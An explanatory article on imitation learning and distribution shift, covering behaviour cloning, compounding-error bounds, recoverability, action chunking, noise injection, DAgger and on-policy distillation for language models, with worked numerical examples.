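# Combining expert demonstrations, teacher policies and a learner's own practice: behaviour outside the demonstrated states

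## What is being combined, and what counts as leaving the demonstrations?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from examples of an expert performing it. In reinforcement learning, another branch, the system practises the task and shifts towards behaviour that earns a higher numerical reward. Engineers use both, often together, to build driving systems, robot arms and language models. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (Zhao, Xin and colleagues, 2026) describes two common recipes for training language models to reason. In one, the model learns to copy a stronger model's worked answers and then practises for reward. In the other, it interleaves practice for reward with training in which the stronger model scores each token (a word or piece of a word) that the weaker one writes.

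Copying is attractive because it is often simple to demonstrate a good robotic grasp but hard to design a reward that would produce one (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*). But the demonstrations cover only the situations the expert got into, and a learner acting for itself will sooner or later get into others.

### Policies, rollouts and two kinds of training

A car learning to keep to the middle of its lane must choose a steering angle at each moment from a camera image. The situation in which it chooses is the *state*, and the steering angle is the *action*. (Strictly, the image is only an observation of the state, since it leaves out things like tyre grip.) A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action $a$ in each state $s$. When the policy drives the car, it picks an action, the road and tyres determine the state that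 results, and the policy picks again. A complete run, with all its states and actions, is a *rollout*.

For a language model, the state is the text so far, including the prompt, and the action is the next token. A rollout is one complete answer. This closely matches the car example, except that physics and other traffic also affect the car's next state. When a model writes an answer alone, the next state is just the current text plus the token it chose, so its own choices determine every state after the prompt.

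*Behaviour cloning* is the plainest way to copy. An expert drives, a recorder stores pairs of state and action, and ordinary supervised learning fits a policy to the pairs. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, give the usual loss for a policy that outputs probabilities, which in simplified notation is

$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\,[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)],$$

where $D$ is the set of recordings and $\theta$ stands for the learner's adjustable weights. The loss is small when the learner gives high probability to what the expert did. Supervised fine-tuning of a language model is the same procedure on texts that people or another model wrote.

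Reinforcement learning maximises a different quantity, the expected sum of rewards over the learner's own rollouts:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

Here $\tau$ is a rollout, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The car might lose a point for every second it spends over the line, and a language model might earn one point for a correct final answer. The second kind of reward carries little information, because it marks a whole solution as wrong without locating the mistake. *On-Policy Distillation*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares learning from it to playing chess with no coach and finding out only who won. It compares copying a stronger model to watching a grandmaster. Every move is instructive, but a novice rarely reaches those positions.

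### Which states the learner meets

The chess comparison turns on where each average runs. The cloning loss averages over states in the expert's recordings, and the reward objective averages over states the learner reaches. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, made this precise. Let $d^t_\pi$ be the distribution of states at time $t$ when policy $\pi$ has made all the choices up to then. Averaging over the $T$ steps of a run gives the distribution of states that the policy visits:

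$$d_\pi = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} d^t_\pi .$$

Behaviour cloning makes the learner's error small under $d_{\pi^*}$, the distribution of states the expert visits, but how well the learner drives depends on its error under its own distribution, $d_\pi$. The difference between the two distributions is called *distribution shift*. Suppose the expert stays within 20 centimetres of the lane centre on every recorded drive, while the learner spends one second in twenty a metre to the left of it. The learner's error on the recordings, however low, does not measure how well it steers during that second.

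Leaving the demonstrations means entering states that have little or no probability under the expert's distribution. Being absent from the recordings isn't enough, because no camera image ever repeats exactly and almost any long text is new. Leaving is therefore a matter of degree. A learner can reach such states through its own actions, such as drifting towards the kerb or making an arithmetic slip in line two of a proof, and these slips can compound. Its circumstances can also change, as when snow falls or a user asks for something no demonstrator ever answered. The two cases need different remedies, because recording where the learner drifts on dry roads produces no examples of driving in snow.

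Leaving the demonstrations does not guarantee failure either. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) describes a simulated driving policy trained on about 3.3 hours of autopilot recordings, none of which showed a recovery. On an otherwise empty road, the policy still sometimes returned to the carriageway after large deviations. The paper gives no recovery rate, as it leaves systematic driving tests to future work. Still, a learner can generalise beyond its examples, and the recordings alone don't show when it will.

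### ALVINN

The problem is almost as old as neural-network driving. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) describes a small network at Carnegie Mellon University that steered a converted Chevrolet van using a 30-by-32-pixel camera image and a laser range finder. Pomerleau trained it on 1,200 computer-generated road images, each labelled with the correct direction. The network then drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second. The image generator varied the vehicle's position relative to the road centre, so the training data included off-centre views from the start.

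Pomerleau wanted to replace the artificial roads with live training, in which the network would learn while a person drove. He foresaw that the network would need examples of returning to the centre after a mistake as well as examples of accurate driving. A competent driver supplies almost no such examples. *SAFER* (2026), a driving paper, makes the same point about today's systems, noting that demonstrations without mistakes contain no corrections.

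His solution appeared in a follow-up paper, *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. Pomerleau shifted each camera image in software seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 0.25 metres. The 14 new images showed the road as it would look from up to 1.75 metres to either side. He adjusted the driver's steering direction for each image to allow for the displacement. He also kept a rolling store of 200 road scenes, because training on a long straight stretch could otherwise make the network lose its ability to take curves. After about five minutes of training while a person drove, the network could steer the van at its top speed of 20 miles per hour.

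Those recoveries came from geometry rather than from a demonstrator, which was possible because the right response to being a metre too far left is easy to calculate. There is no such formula for a language model halfway through a flawed argument. The method has limits even for driving. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) uses a modern descendant of it at the driver-assistance company comma.ai, re-rendering recorded video from a displaced viewpoint. The pictures degrade as the displacement grows, so it is typically kept under four metres. Worse, the visual flaws correlate with the size of the shift, and the policy learns to use them as a cue, which is absent on real roads.

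The underlying problem remains. Goff and colleagues tested whether driving policies could find the lane centre. The policy trained only on recordings passed 5 of 24 tests, while those that practised in simulation passed all 24, even though the recordings-only policy had lower error on recorded data.

### Measuring the distance from a teacher

Pomerleau's driver gave one steering direction per image. When the teacher is itself a model, it can give the probability of every action, and training needs a measure of how far the learner's probabilities are from the teacher's. The standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, defines as

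$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)} .$$

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, because the average is taken under the distribution written first. *Forward KL* puts the teacher first and *reverse KL* puts the learner first.

Say the car comes up behind a cyclist and can either wait or overtake.

| Teacher (wait / overtake) | Learner (wait / overtake) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
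|---|---|---|---|
| 99% / 1% | 50% / 50% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 50% / 50% | 99% / 1% | 1.61 | 0.64 |

In the top row the forward figure is 0.99 ln(0.99/0.50) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.50), or about 0.64. The learner overtakes half the time where the teacher almost never would, but forward KL gives overtaking a weight of only 1%. Reverse KL gives it the learner's own 50% and is about two and a half times as large. In the bottom row the learner almost never does something the teacher does half the time, and forward KL is the larger. *Learning What to Imitate* (2026) uses the usual terms, calling forward KL mode-covering because it pushes the learner to put some probability wherever the teacher does, and reverse KL mode-seeking because it penalises putting probability where the teacher avoids it. A learner able to match its teacher exactly would learn the same policy under either, so the choice matters for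 learners that can't, such as a small model copying a large one.

The direction of the KL divergence and the states it is averaged over are separate choices, though people often conflate them. For whole texts, the direction determines the states, because forward KL averages over texts the teacher would write and reverse KL over texts the learner would write. Zhao and colleagues show that the two can be chosen independently when the comparison is made token by token, which gives four combinations. Forward KL on the teacher's texts is, in effect, supervised fine-tuning. Forward KL on the learner's texts corresponds to DAgger, a method from robotics in which the teacher labels states the learner reached. Reverse KL on the learner's texts is on-policy distillation, and reverse KL on the teacher's texts resembles reinforcement learning from a fixed dataset. Neither direction directly constrains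 the learner in states that are left out of the average.

### Three ways for a teacher to take part

How a teacher takes part in training decides which states enter the average, and each way asks something different of the teacher.

The least demanding source is a recording of the teacher performing the task, because the teacher is not needed afterwards. Santana notes that the demonstrator may be a person at the controls, a hand-written program or an already trained policy. For language models, a file of another model's answers is enough, without access to its probabilities or any further use of the model. Foster and colleagues give this as the reason recordings remain the dominant source in practice. However, a recording contains only states the teacher reached.

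A teacher can also label states that the learner reaches. The learner acts, and the teacher gives the action it would have taken in each state. The teacher must therefore label many states it did not choose, which Foster and colleagues note can be costly or infeasible. According to the survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), the expert in DAgger was usually another algorithm because every sample needed a new label. In *HG-DAgger* (2018), Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues argue that a person who steers without full control of the car perceives a lag in its response, which is likely to make their labels worse. The drive can also be less safe because the partly trained policy has at least part of the control.

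Labelling suits language models much better. A teacher model can score a learner's whole answer in a single pass, and a bad answer does no harm during training. However, the method needs the teacher's token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. The two models must also split text into tokens in the same way, or use some method to align their tokens.

The third possibility is for the teacher to take control. Kelly and colleagues let a human expert watch the learner drive, take over when the situation looks bad, and hand back control afterwards. The system learns from what the expert did while in control. In other versions, which Gao and colleagues survey, the robot itself asks for help. Besides knowing the right action, the teacher has to take over safely from wherever the learner left the car, at full speed and without warning.

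It also changes what the data contain. *Old Experience, New Lessons* (2026) describes a robot arrangement of this kind in which each step's record holds the robot's action, the human's corrective action or a blank, and a flag for whether the human intervened. During a full correction, the robot's proposed action is logged but not executed, so its consequences stay unknown. The language-model equivalent would be a teacher that interrupts a half-written answer and finishes it.

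### Three meanings of inherited safety

Suppose the expert driver always leaves room for cyclists. Saying that a learner has inherited this habit could mean three things, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

It could mean that the learner leaves room in the kinds of situation the expert demonstrated. Checking this takes only fresh recordings of the expert, in which the two policies' actions can be compared state by state. Behaviour cloning directly trains the learner to do this.

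A stronger claim is that the learner leaves room in new situations, such as when it has drifted towards the kerb or meets its first cargo bike. Recordings can't test this, so someone has to let the learner act, or construct the situation, and judge the result by some standard of safety. Comparison with the expert may not be possible, because the expert may never have been in that situation and may have no reliable habit there. Comma.ai's lane-centre tests work this way, and its recordings-only policy is an example of a learner that looks good by the weaker standard but fails the stronger one.

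The remaining claim concerns whether the habit survives further training. Engineers rarely stop at one round. They might next train the car for a smoother ride, or a language model for mathematics, with no cyclists or harmful requests in the new data. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two language models of the same size, one of which had safety-related material in its original training. After identical safety training, both refused harmful requests satisfactorily. Both were then trained on harmless school mathematics problems. Compliance with harmful requests rose sharply in the ordinary model and stayed low in the other.

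Shang and colleagues measure durability as how much the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests a model complies with, rises after the extra training. The starting rate has to be reported too, because a model that already complied with most harmful requests would show hardly any rise.

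## Why does a learner trained only on demonstrations go wrong when it leaves them?

A cloned policy often leaves the demonstrated states by making a small mistake. The demonstrations contain no example for the new state, so the policy is more likely to err again, and the next error takes it further from them. Researchers call this *compounding error*, and their estimates of how fast it grows with the length of the task have changed a good deal since 2010.

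### The quadratic bound

The classic result comes from Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. It concerns a task of $T$ steps in which each step costs between 0 and 1. Let $C(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of a run under policy $\pi$, and let $\pi^*$ be the expert. The learner's error rate $\epsilon$ is the probability that it picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the states the expert visits. Then

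$$C(\pi) \le C(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon .$$

The argument is short if the expert always picks the same action in the same state. Until the learner's first mistake, its run is one the expert could have produced. Its chance of making that first mistake at step $t$ is therefore at most $\epsilon_t$, its error rate on the expert's states at that step. After the mistake the recordings give no assurance about anything, so the worst case is a cost of 1 at that step and at every later one, which makes $T-t+1$ in all. Adding up over the steps gives

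$$C(\pi) - C(\pi^*) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon_t\,(T-t+1).$$

If the error rate is the same at every step, the sum is $\epsilon T(T+1)/2$. (Lecture notes by Bagnell, Duisterhof and colleagues (2025), *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL*, give $\epsilon T(T-1)/2$ because they leave out the cost of the mistaken step itself.) The sum is largest when all the errors fall on the first step. The error rate there is then $T\epsilon$ and each mistake spoils all $T$ steps, so the sum is $T^2\epsilon$.

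Take a learner with $\epsilon = 0.01$ on a 100-step task, and suppose it never recovers, so that every step from its first mistake onwards is bad. The chance that it has slipped by step $t$ is $1-0.99^t$. The expected number of bad steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1-0.99^t\right) = 100 - 99\left(1-0.99^{100}\right) \approx 37 .$$

If the learner undid every mistake at once, it would expect one bad step.

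| Error rate | Steps | Bad steps, no recovery | Bad steps, instant recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 37 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 114 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 200 | 18.8 | 0.2 |

At the lower error rate, doubling the length of the task almost quadruples the number of bad steps, as the formula predicts. At the higher rate, the number grows more slowly because most of the longer runs have already failed, and the number of bad steps in a run can't exceed its length.

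The learner may recover from a mistake. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. It trains on correct previous items but then runs on its own predictions. Their formula for the expected number of mistakes follows if a slip makes the program's predictions wrong until another slip happens to correct them. For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.01, it gives about 29 mistakes.

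### Recoverability

Those 37 bad steps could have happened in two ways. The car might have gone over a cliff, where no driver could help, or onto the verge, where any driver could steer back but the recordings never showed the learner how. *Recoverability* measures which of these situations the learner is in.

Let $Q^*_t(s,a)$ be the expected cost from step $t$ to the end of the run if the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the expert takes over straight afterwards. A task is recoverable with constant $u$ if

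$$Q^*_t(s,a) - Q^*_t(s,\pi^*(s)) \le u$$

for every state, action and time. One wrong action then costs at most $u$ more than the right one, provided the expert handles the rest. Bagnell and colleagues compare walking across a wide, flat field with walking along a narrow mountain ridge. The walker may stumble equally often in both places, but $u$ is small on the field and enormous on the ridge. With costs of at most 1 per step, $u$ never needs to exceed $T$.

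With this constant, Ross and colleagues prove a bound that grows only linearly with the length of the task:

$$C(\pi) \le C(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon' .$$

The proof compares a series of policies that follow the learner for some number of steps and the expert after that. Letting the learner act for one more step changes a single action. That action differs from the expert's with probability $\epsilon'$ on average, and when it does, it adds at most $u$ to the cost. Going from all expert to all learner takes $T$ such changes, so the total extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon'$. If $u$ is 3 and $\epsilon'$ is 0.01, the learner incurs at most 3 steps' worth of extra cost on a 100-step task.

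The bound depends on $\epsilon'$, the error rate on the states the *learner* visits. Behaviour cloning reduces only $\epsilon$, and a policy can have a tiny $\epsilon$ while being wrong almost everywhere off the expert's path. A cloned driver can therefore fail even on a road where mistakes are easy to correct. DAgger uses the teacher's labels to reduce $\epsilon'$ as well, which is why its guarantee is linear in $T$. That guarantee is weak on the ridge, where $u$ is close to $T$ and the bound is quadratic again.

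### Counting whole runs instead of steps

The quadratic bound became a standard argument for having a teacher available during training. Foster and colleagues showed that it overstates how badly cloning does in an important class of cases. Ross and Bagnell had taken the error rate per step as given, but Foster and colleagues started from the number of recordings, $n$, and worked out how often a learner trained on them departs from the expert at any point in a run.

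If $p$ is that probability, the expected extra cost is at most $Tp$, because a run without a mistake has no extra cost and a run with one has at most $T$. The chance of at least one mistake in $T$ steps is at most $T\epsilon$, which gives the quadratic bound $T^2\epsilon$. But complete recordings limit $p$ directly, and that limit need not depend on the length of the run.

The reason is easiest to see with a finite list of $N$ deterministic policies, one of which is the expert's own. A policy that would slip on at least a share $p$ of runs has at most a $(1-p)^n$ chance of agreeing with all $n$ recordings. The chance that any such policy on the list matches them all is therefore at most $N(1-p)^n$. With a million policies and 1,000 recordings, a learner that picks any policy consistent with all the recordings will, with 99% confidence, slip on fewer than 1.85% of runs. Even if every step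 of those runs is bad, the average is at most 1.85 bad steps in a 100-step task and 3.7 in a 200-step task, so the bound grows in proportion to the task's length.

Foster and colleagues extend this to learners that output probabilities and train with the log loss, the usual loss for behaviour cloning. Log loss suits the purpose because the losses at the separate steps add up to the loss on the whole run. Fitting the steps therefore also fits the distribution of complete runs. Leaving out constants, the extra cost is at most about

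$$\frac{T\log N}{n}.$$

If the total reward for a run is capped, for example at one point for a correct final answer, even the factor $T$ disappears.

This linear result holds for a deterministic expert and a learner that uses the same policy at every time step. If the learner could instead pick a different policy from a million options at each of 100 steps, it would have $10^{600}$ possible combinations. The logarithm of the number of choices would be 100 times as large as with a single shared policy, and the quadratic growth would return. Most modern driving networks and language models share one set of weights across all steps.

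A more doubtful assumption is that the learner can represent the expert's policy. A small model may be unable to reproduce what a large one does. A learner that lacks one of its teacher's sensors may also come to rely on a misleading cue, which is known as causal confusion. In such cases $p$ can stay high no matter how many demonstrations the learner trains on.

Foster and colleagues also proved that querying the expert during training cannot improve on the linear rate in general without further assumptions about the policy class. For example, suppose one drive in a thousand starts on a road with unusual markings, and the learner cannot work out the right response from other roads. There is more than a one-in-three chance that no such road comes up in 1,000 drives. If none does, even a teacher who sits beside the learner on every drive will provide no useful labels for it. Queries can still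 help when the learner fits a separate policy for each step, or when its policy class does not contain the expert.

Their experiments fit the theory only in part. They measured regret, the gap between the expert's total reward and the learner's, on tasks of 50 to 500 steps. Regret did not grow with task length in Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, or in the Atari game BeamRider. It did grow in a driving task called Car and in Dyck, where a model has to write correctly matched brackets. The bound allows for such growth, since longer strings of brackets may need a more complicated policy, but that makes it harder to predict whether regret will grow with length on a new task.

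The linear bound also does not show that a learner behaves well outside the demonstrations. It assumes the worst about what happens after a mistake, counting the whole run as a failure. With enough recordings, it guarantees that departures from the demonstrations are rare on runs that start the way the expert's did, but this does not cover a car driving in snow if the demonstrations included no snow.

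### When the learner can only be nearly right

The argument from whole runs needs $p$ to be well below 1, which is possible when actions are tokens or buttons. The argument fails when the action is a steering angle. If the expert turns the wheel by 3.27 degrees and the learner by 3.26, that counts as a mistake, and the learner will make one on practically every run.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) illustrates this with a function of one variable. From $n$ exact examples, a learner can get within about $1/n$ of the function on average, but in the worst case it has zero chance of matching the function exactly at a new point. Then $p$ is 1, and the bound on total loss over $T$ steps is just $T$. How well the learner does then depends on whether its small errors grow during the run.

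They can grow exponentially, even in systems that look very forgiving. Simchowitz and colleagues study systems that are *exponentially stable*, which means that the effect of any nudge dies away at a steady rate. Formally, start the same system from two states $x_1$ and $x'_1$, and feed it two sequences of actions $u_k$ and $u'_k$. The gap between the two runs must satisfy

$$\|x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\| \le C\rho^{t}\|x_1-x'_1\| + \sum_{k=1}^{t} C\rho^{\,t-k}\|u_k-u'_k\|$$

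for some $C \ge 1$ and some $\rho$ between 0 and 1. Because $\rho$ is below 1, old differences count for less and less. They require this both when nobody reacts to the state and when the expert is in control.

Even so, they construct a family of such systems in which every method of a broad class fails on at least one. These methods may use the recordings in any way, but they cannot practise on the system, and they must output a smooth policy that is either deterministic or has the same random noise in every state. On the system where a method fails, its policy's error when it acts is at least of the order of $1.05^T$ times the error achievable on the expert's recordings, until it reaches a ceiling. That factor is about 130 for $T = 100$ steps and 17,000 for $T = 200$. The result also applies to offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed dataset with rewards attached. If the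 system is unstable when left to itself, the factor can be $2^T$, and the result covers every learner, however complicated its policy.

The proof relies on two systems that produce identical recordings but need opposite corrections. A one-dimensional case from the paper shows the difficulty. Let $x_t$ be the distance off course and $u_t$ the correction, with

$$x_{t+1} = \pm\rho\,x_t + u_t ,$$

where $\rho$ is now a number above 1 and the learner doesn't know whether the sign is plus or minus. The expert does know it and stays exactly on course, so the recordings contain no clue. The learner starts slightly off course and applies a correction proportional to its error, $u_t = kx_t$. Each step multiplies the error by either $k+\rho$ or $k-\rho$, and no choice of $k$ makes both smaller than 1 in size. Say $\rho$ is 1.1. Choosing $k=-1.1$ removes the error at once if the sign is plus, but multiplies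 it by $-2.2$ at every step if the sign is minus. Doing nothing turns an error of one millimetre into almost 14 metres after 100 steps.

The stable version needs at least two dimensions. Doing nothing would be safe there, but the learner has to copy the expert's actions in the direction the recordings cover. In one of the two systems, an interaction between the directions had kept errors from growing, and the copied actions cancel it. The learner then needs a correction in the other direction, where it has no data, and a correction that stabilises one system destabilises the other.

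Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated a hard system of this kind. As they trained an ordinary cloned network, its error on held-out recordings fell while its error in actual runs rose. Random actions did better than any trained policy they tried, because the system damps noise that does not respond to its state. Comma.ai's lane-centre tests showed a milder version of the same mismatch.

The exponential result is consistent with the linear one because Foster and colleagues assume that the learner can match the expert exactly on most runs. Simchowitz and colleagues show that this cannot be done in general when actions are continuous. Rounding every angle to the nearest tenth of a degree does not solve the problem, because the rounding error can also grow exponentially. A language model's actions are tokens, which are discrete, so the exponential result does not apply to it.

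The exponential theorem is about the worst system in a family, and error grows more slowly in many others. Walker2d therefore doesn't contradict it, even though its actions are continuous and its regret did not grow with length. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the learned policy happens to keep the system stable, its error when acting is at most a constant multiple of its error on the recordings. But a learner that doesn't know the dynamics cannot guarantee this stability from recordings alone.

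### Predicting in chunks and adding noise

Changing the form of the policy and changing the recordings are two ways to avoid the exponential result without bringing the teacher back for every new version of the learner. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses a common robotics practice of each kind and proves when it works.

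In *action chunking*, the policy observes the state once, predicts the next several actions, and carries them out without observing the state again. This helps in the hard systems that are stable when left alone, although control engineers traditionally warn against it. In those systems, errors grow because the learner keeps reacting to them in the wrong way. During a chunk it doesn't react, so the system's own stability shrinks the error before the learner next observes the state. Zhang and colleagues prove that with long enough chunks, the error over a whole run is at most a constant times the error on the expert's recordings, however long the run. The chunks can be fairly short, since the required length grows only with the logarithm of the system's constants. The proof also assumes that the policy would be stable in the version of the system implicit in its own predictions.

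In practice, the most important condition is that the system is stable without feedback. Robot arms often meet this condition because the policy outputs target positions and a fast low-level controller moves the arm to them. A car in a lane fails it because if the car points slightly to the left, it keeps drifting left until somebody steers.

Zhang and colleagues tested chunking on a difficult simulated task from the robomimic benchmark, in which a robot arm hangs up a tool. They gave the policy the full state and used a deterministic expert, so any benefit from chunking could not come only from compensating for missing information or varied demonstrations. Executing slightly longer chunks of actions greatly improved the success rate. Predicting several actions but executing only the first before observing the state again did not bring the same benefit. Chunking severely hurt performance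 on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that is unstable without feedback.

For unstable systems, the demonstrations have to be recorded differently. *Noise injection* adds a small random disturbance to the expert's chosen action before it is carried out. This pushes the system off course, so the expert's next action is a correction. The dataset stores the action the expert intended, without the noise. Pomerleau's shifted camera images served a similar purpose, but those corrections had to be calculated, whereas here the expert supplies them.

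Random noise might seem a crude way to find the states that matter. It works because a learner's mistakes also reach the system through its actions. The disturbances therefore push the state most strongly in the directions where mistakes would be most amplified, and the dataset gets the most examples there. Zhang and colleagues prove that the error over a run is then at most of the order of

$$\frac{T}{\sigma^2} \times \text{error on the recordings},$$

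where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise and half the recordings are noisy. Both errors are sums of squared differences. The growth with $T$ is linear at worst, even for systems that are unstable without control.

This guarantee holds only if the expert can steady the system after a disturbance and the dynamics and policies are smooth. Smoothness also limits how large the noise can be. Some demonstrations must be recorded without noise, because noise shifts the average path in a nonlinear system, and a learner trained only on noisy demonstrations may never learn the undisturbed path accurately.

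In tests on HalfCheetah and on Humanoid, a simulated human figure, noise injection performed about as well as DAgger and DART, an older method that shapes the noise to the learner's errors. It used only one round of data collection, during which the learner never acted. With large disturbances on HalfCheetah, using the noisy actions as training labels severely hurt performance, while using the intended actions improved it.

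Noise has practical limits too. Zhang and colleagues caution that it may be undesirable for highly dexterous robots, and few people would want it added to the steering of a car on a public road. The recoveries it produces also stay close to the expert's path, since the guarantee holds only for noise below a certain size. A learner that has drifted far from that path, or that starts somewhere no expert did, still has no examples to follow. Zhang and colleagues leave open how much a teacher could add by repeatedly labelling the states the learner reaches.

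## What changes when the teacher labels the states the learner reaches?

Noise injection produces corrections close to the expert's path, whether or not a particular learner goes wrong there. Ross and colleagues introduced DAgger, which lets the learner act to reveal where it goes wrong. The name is short for dataset aggregation, because the labels from every round are added to one dataset.

### How a round works

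The first round is usually plain behaviour cloning on the teacher's own runs. Each later round $i$ has three steps:

1. The learner performs the task. At every step there is a probability $\beta_i$ that the teacher's action replaces the learner's.
2. The teacher gives the action it would take in each state of the run, whichever of the two was in control there.
3. These labelled states join the dataset, and supervised learning fits a new policy to the whole of it.

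After the last round, the engineer compares all the policies on validation data and keeps the best.

Step 1 mixes the teacher's actions with the learner's because the first few policies are poor. A kart that leaves the track at the second corner fills the dataset with states that no later policy will visit, and some help from the teacher gets it further round. The help has to fade quickly because, even with $\beta$ at 0.01, the teacher acts at least once in 63% of 100-step runs, so many of the states still depend partly on the teacher's actions. Ross and colleagues found that the simplest schedule, in which the teacher controls the whole first round and none of the later ones, often works best.

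Keeping the data from earlier rounds also matters. Suppose the learner drifts left in round two, so nearly all of the teacher's labels from that round are "steer right". A policy trained on those labels alone would veer right in round three. A policy trained on both rounds can learn to go straight in the centre of the lane and to steer right only when it is left of centre.

### The no-regret argument

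The proof of DAgger's guarantee treats training as a repeated game. Before each round the learner commits to a policy $\hat\pi_i$. The round then produces a batch of states, and the policy's loss $\ell_i(\hat\pi_i)$ measures how much it disagrees with the teacher on them. A method of choosing policies has *no regret* if, over many rounds, its average loss gets as low as that of the best single policy picked with hindsight:

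$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\hat\pi_i) \;\le\; \underbrace{\min_{\pi}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi)}_{\epsilon_N} + \gamma_N, \qquad \gamma_N \to 0 .$$

Without mixing, the states in round $i$ come from running $\hat\pi_i$ itself. The left-hand side is therefore the average error of the policies, each measured on the states it reached. At least one policy is no worse than the average, so at least one has an error of at most $\epsilon_N + \gamma_N$ on its own states. (With mixing, the bound gains an extra term that shrinks as $\beta_i$ falls.)

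Retraining on all the data so far is a no-regret method if the loss is strongly convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. One more round of data then shifts that point only slightly, so the policy that was best for the first 20 rounds is nearly the best for the first 21. Simple linear controllers can have strongly convex losses, but neural networks do not, so the case for using DAgger with neural networks rests more on experiments than on this proof.

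Putting the result into the recoverability bound gives

$$C(\hat\pi) \le C(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + \text{a constant}$$

after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$. The important quantity is now $\epsilon_N$, the error of the best available policy on all the states collected. If the learner is too simple to copy the teacher in all those states, $\epsilon_N$ stays high no matter how many rounds it trains for.

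### A kart, Mario and handwriting

Ross and colleagues first tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a floating track that the kart could fall off at any point. A person supplied the correct steering for each image, and the learner was a linear controller that took a 25 by 19 pixel image as input. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. With behaviour cloning, extra laps brought no improvement, because the expert's laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover. With SMILe, an earlier method that picks at random among the policies trained so far, the kart still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, it almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never did after 15.

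In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. The score was the distance Mario covered before dying, running out of time or finishing a stage of about 4,250 units. The policy cloned from the planner's recordings often got stuck against obstacles, because the planner always jumped from some way back and its recordings had no examples of what to do right next to one. DAgger's learner also got stuck at first, but the planner labelled those states and later policies got out of them.

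DAgger's best average distance was 3,030, with $\beta$ halving every round, compared with 2,980 with no mixing after the first round. The unmixed version probably did slightly worse because its early rounds collected many images of Mario stuck in the same place. Even the best policy covered only about 70% of an average stage, far less than a near-optimal planner.

The third test was reading handwritten words letter by letter, with the previous guess as a clue to the next letter. A program that ignored the previous letter got 82% of letters right. Training with the correct previous letter raised this to 83.6%, and DAgger, which trained with the program's own previous guess instead, reached 85.5%. The gain is modest, probably because a wrong guess changes only a small part of the program's next input. Retraining on all the data also mattered less in this test. A rival method that relied entirely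 on its newest policy was unstable in Mario but did about as well as DAgger on handwriting.

### What would each action cost?

DAgger treats every disagreement with the teacher as equally bad. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) gives the example of a car learning to drive beside a cliff. If the car goes straight over the edge, the expert's steering from then on is "straight ahead". That is very easy to copy, so a method that counts only agreement could settle on this policy. In the paper's alternative, AggreVaTe, the learner drives until a random moment, tries some action, and hands over to the expert for the rest of the run. AggreVaTe records the total cost from that moment for that action in that state, and trains the next policy to choose low-cost actions. Driving off the cliff therefore has a much higher cost than a clumsy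 but harmless turn.

These scores reflect how the run would go if an expert finished it, which can mislead a weaker learner. Ross and Bagnell imagine a short route along a narrow road with a cliff on either side, and a longer, safer one. The expert handles the narrow road easily, so turning onto it gets a good score. A learner that cannot drive the narrow road will still choose it and eventually fall off, even if it could have managed the longer route.

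### On-policy distillation

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, applied DAgger's idea to language models by treating distillation as imitation of an expert that can be queried. Their method, GKD (Generalized Knowledge Distillation), takes a chosen fraction of the training texts from the learner and the rest from a fixed dataset. Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *MiniLLM*, developed a closely related method at about the same time.

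The version that Thinking Machines popularised in October 2025 is simple. The learner writes an answer $x$, and each token receives the penalty

$$\log \pi_\theta(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1..t}) - \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1..t}).$$

The penalty for each token the learner writes is the log of the learner's probability for that token divided by the teacher's. Averaged over the tokens the learner might write next, this penalty is the reverse KL divergence from the teacher in the state the learner has reached. If the learner gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.01, the penalty is log(0.5/0.01) = log 50, or about 3.9. If the teacher had given it 0.9, the penalty would be about −0.6, which counts as a reward. A reinforcement learning update then makes heavily penalised tokens less likely and rewarded ones more likely.

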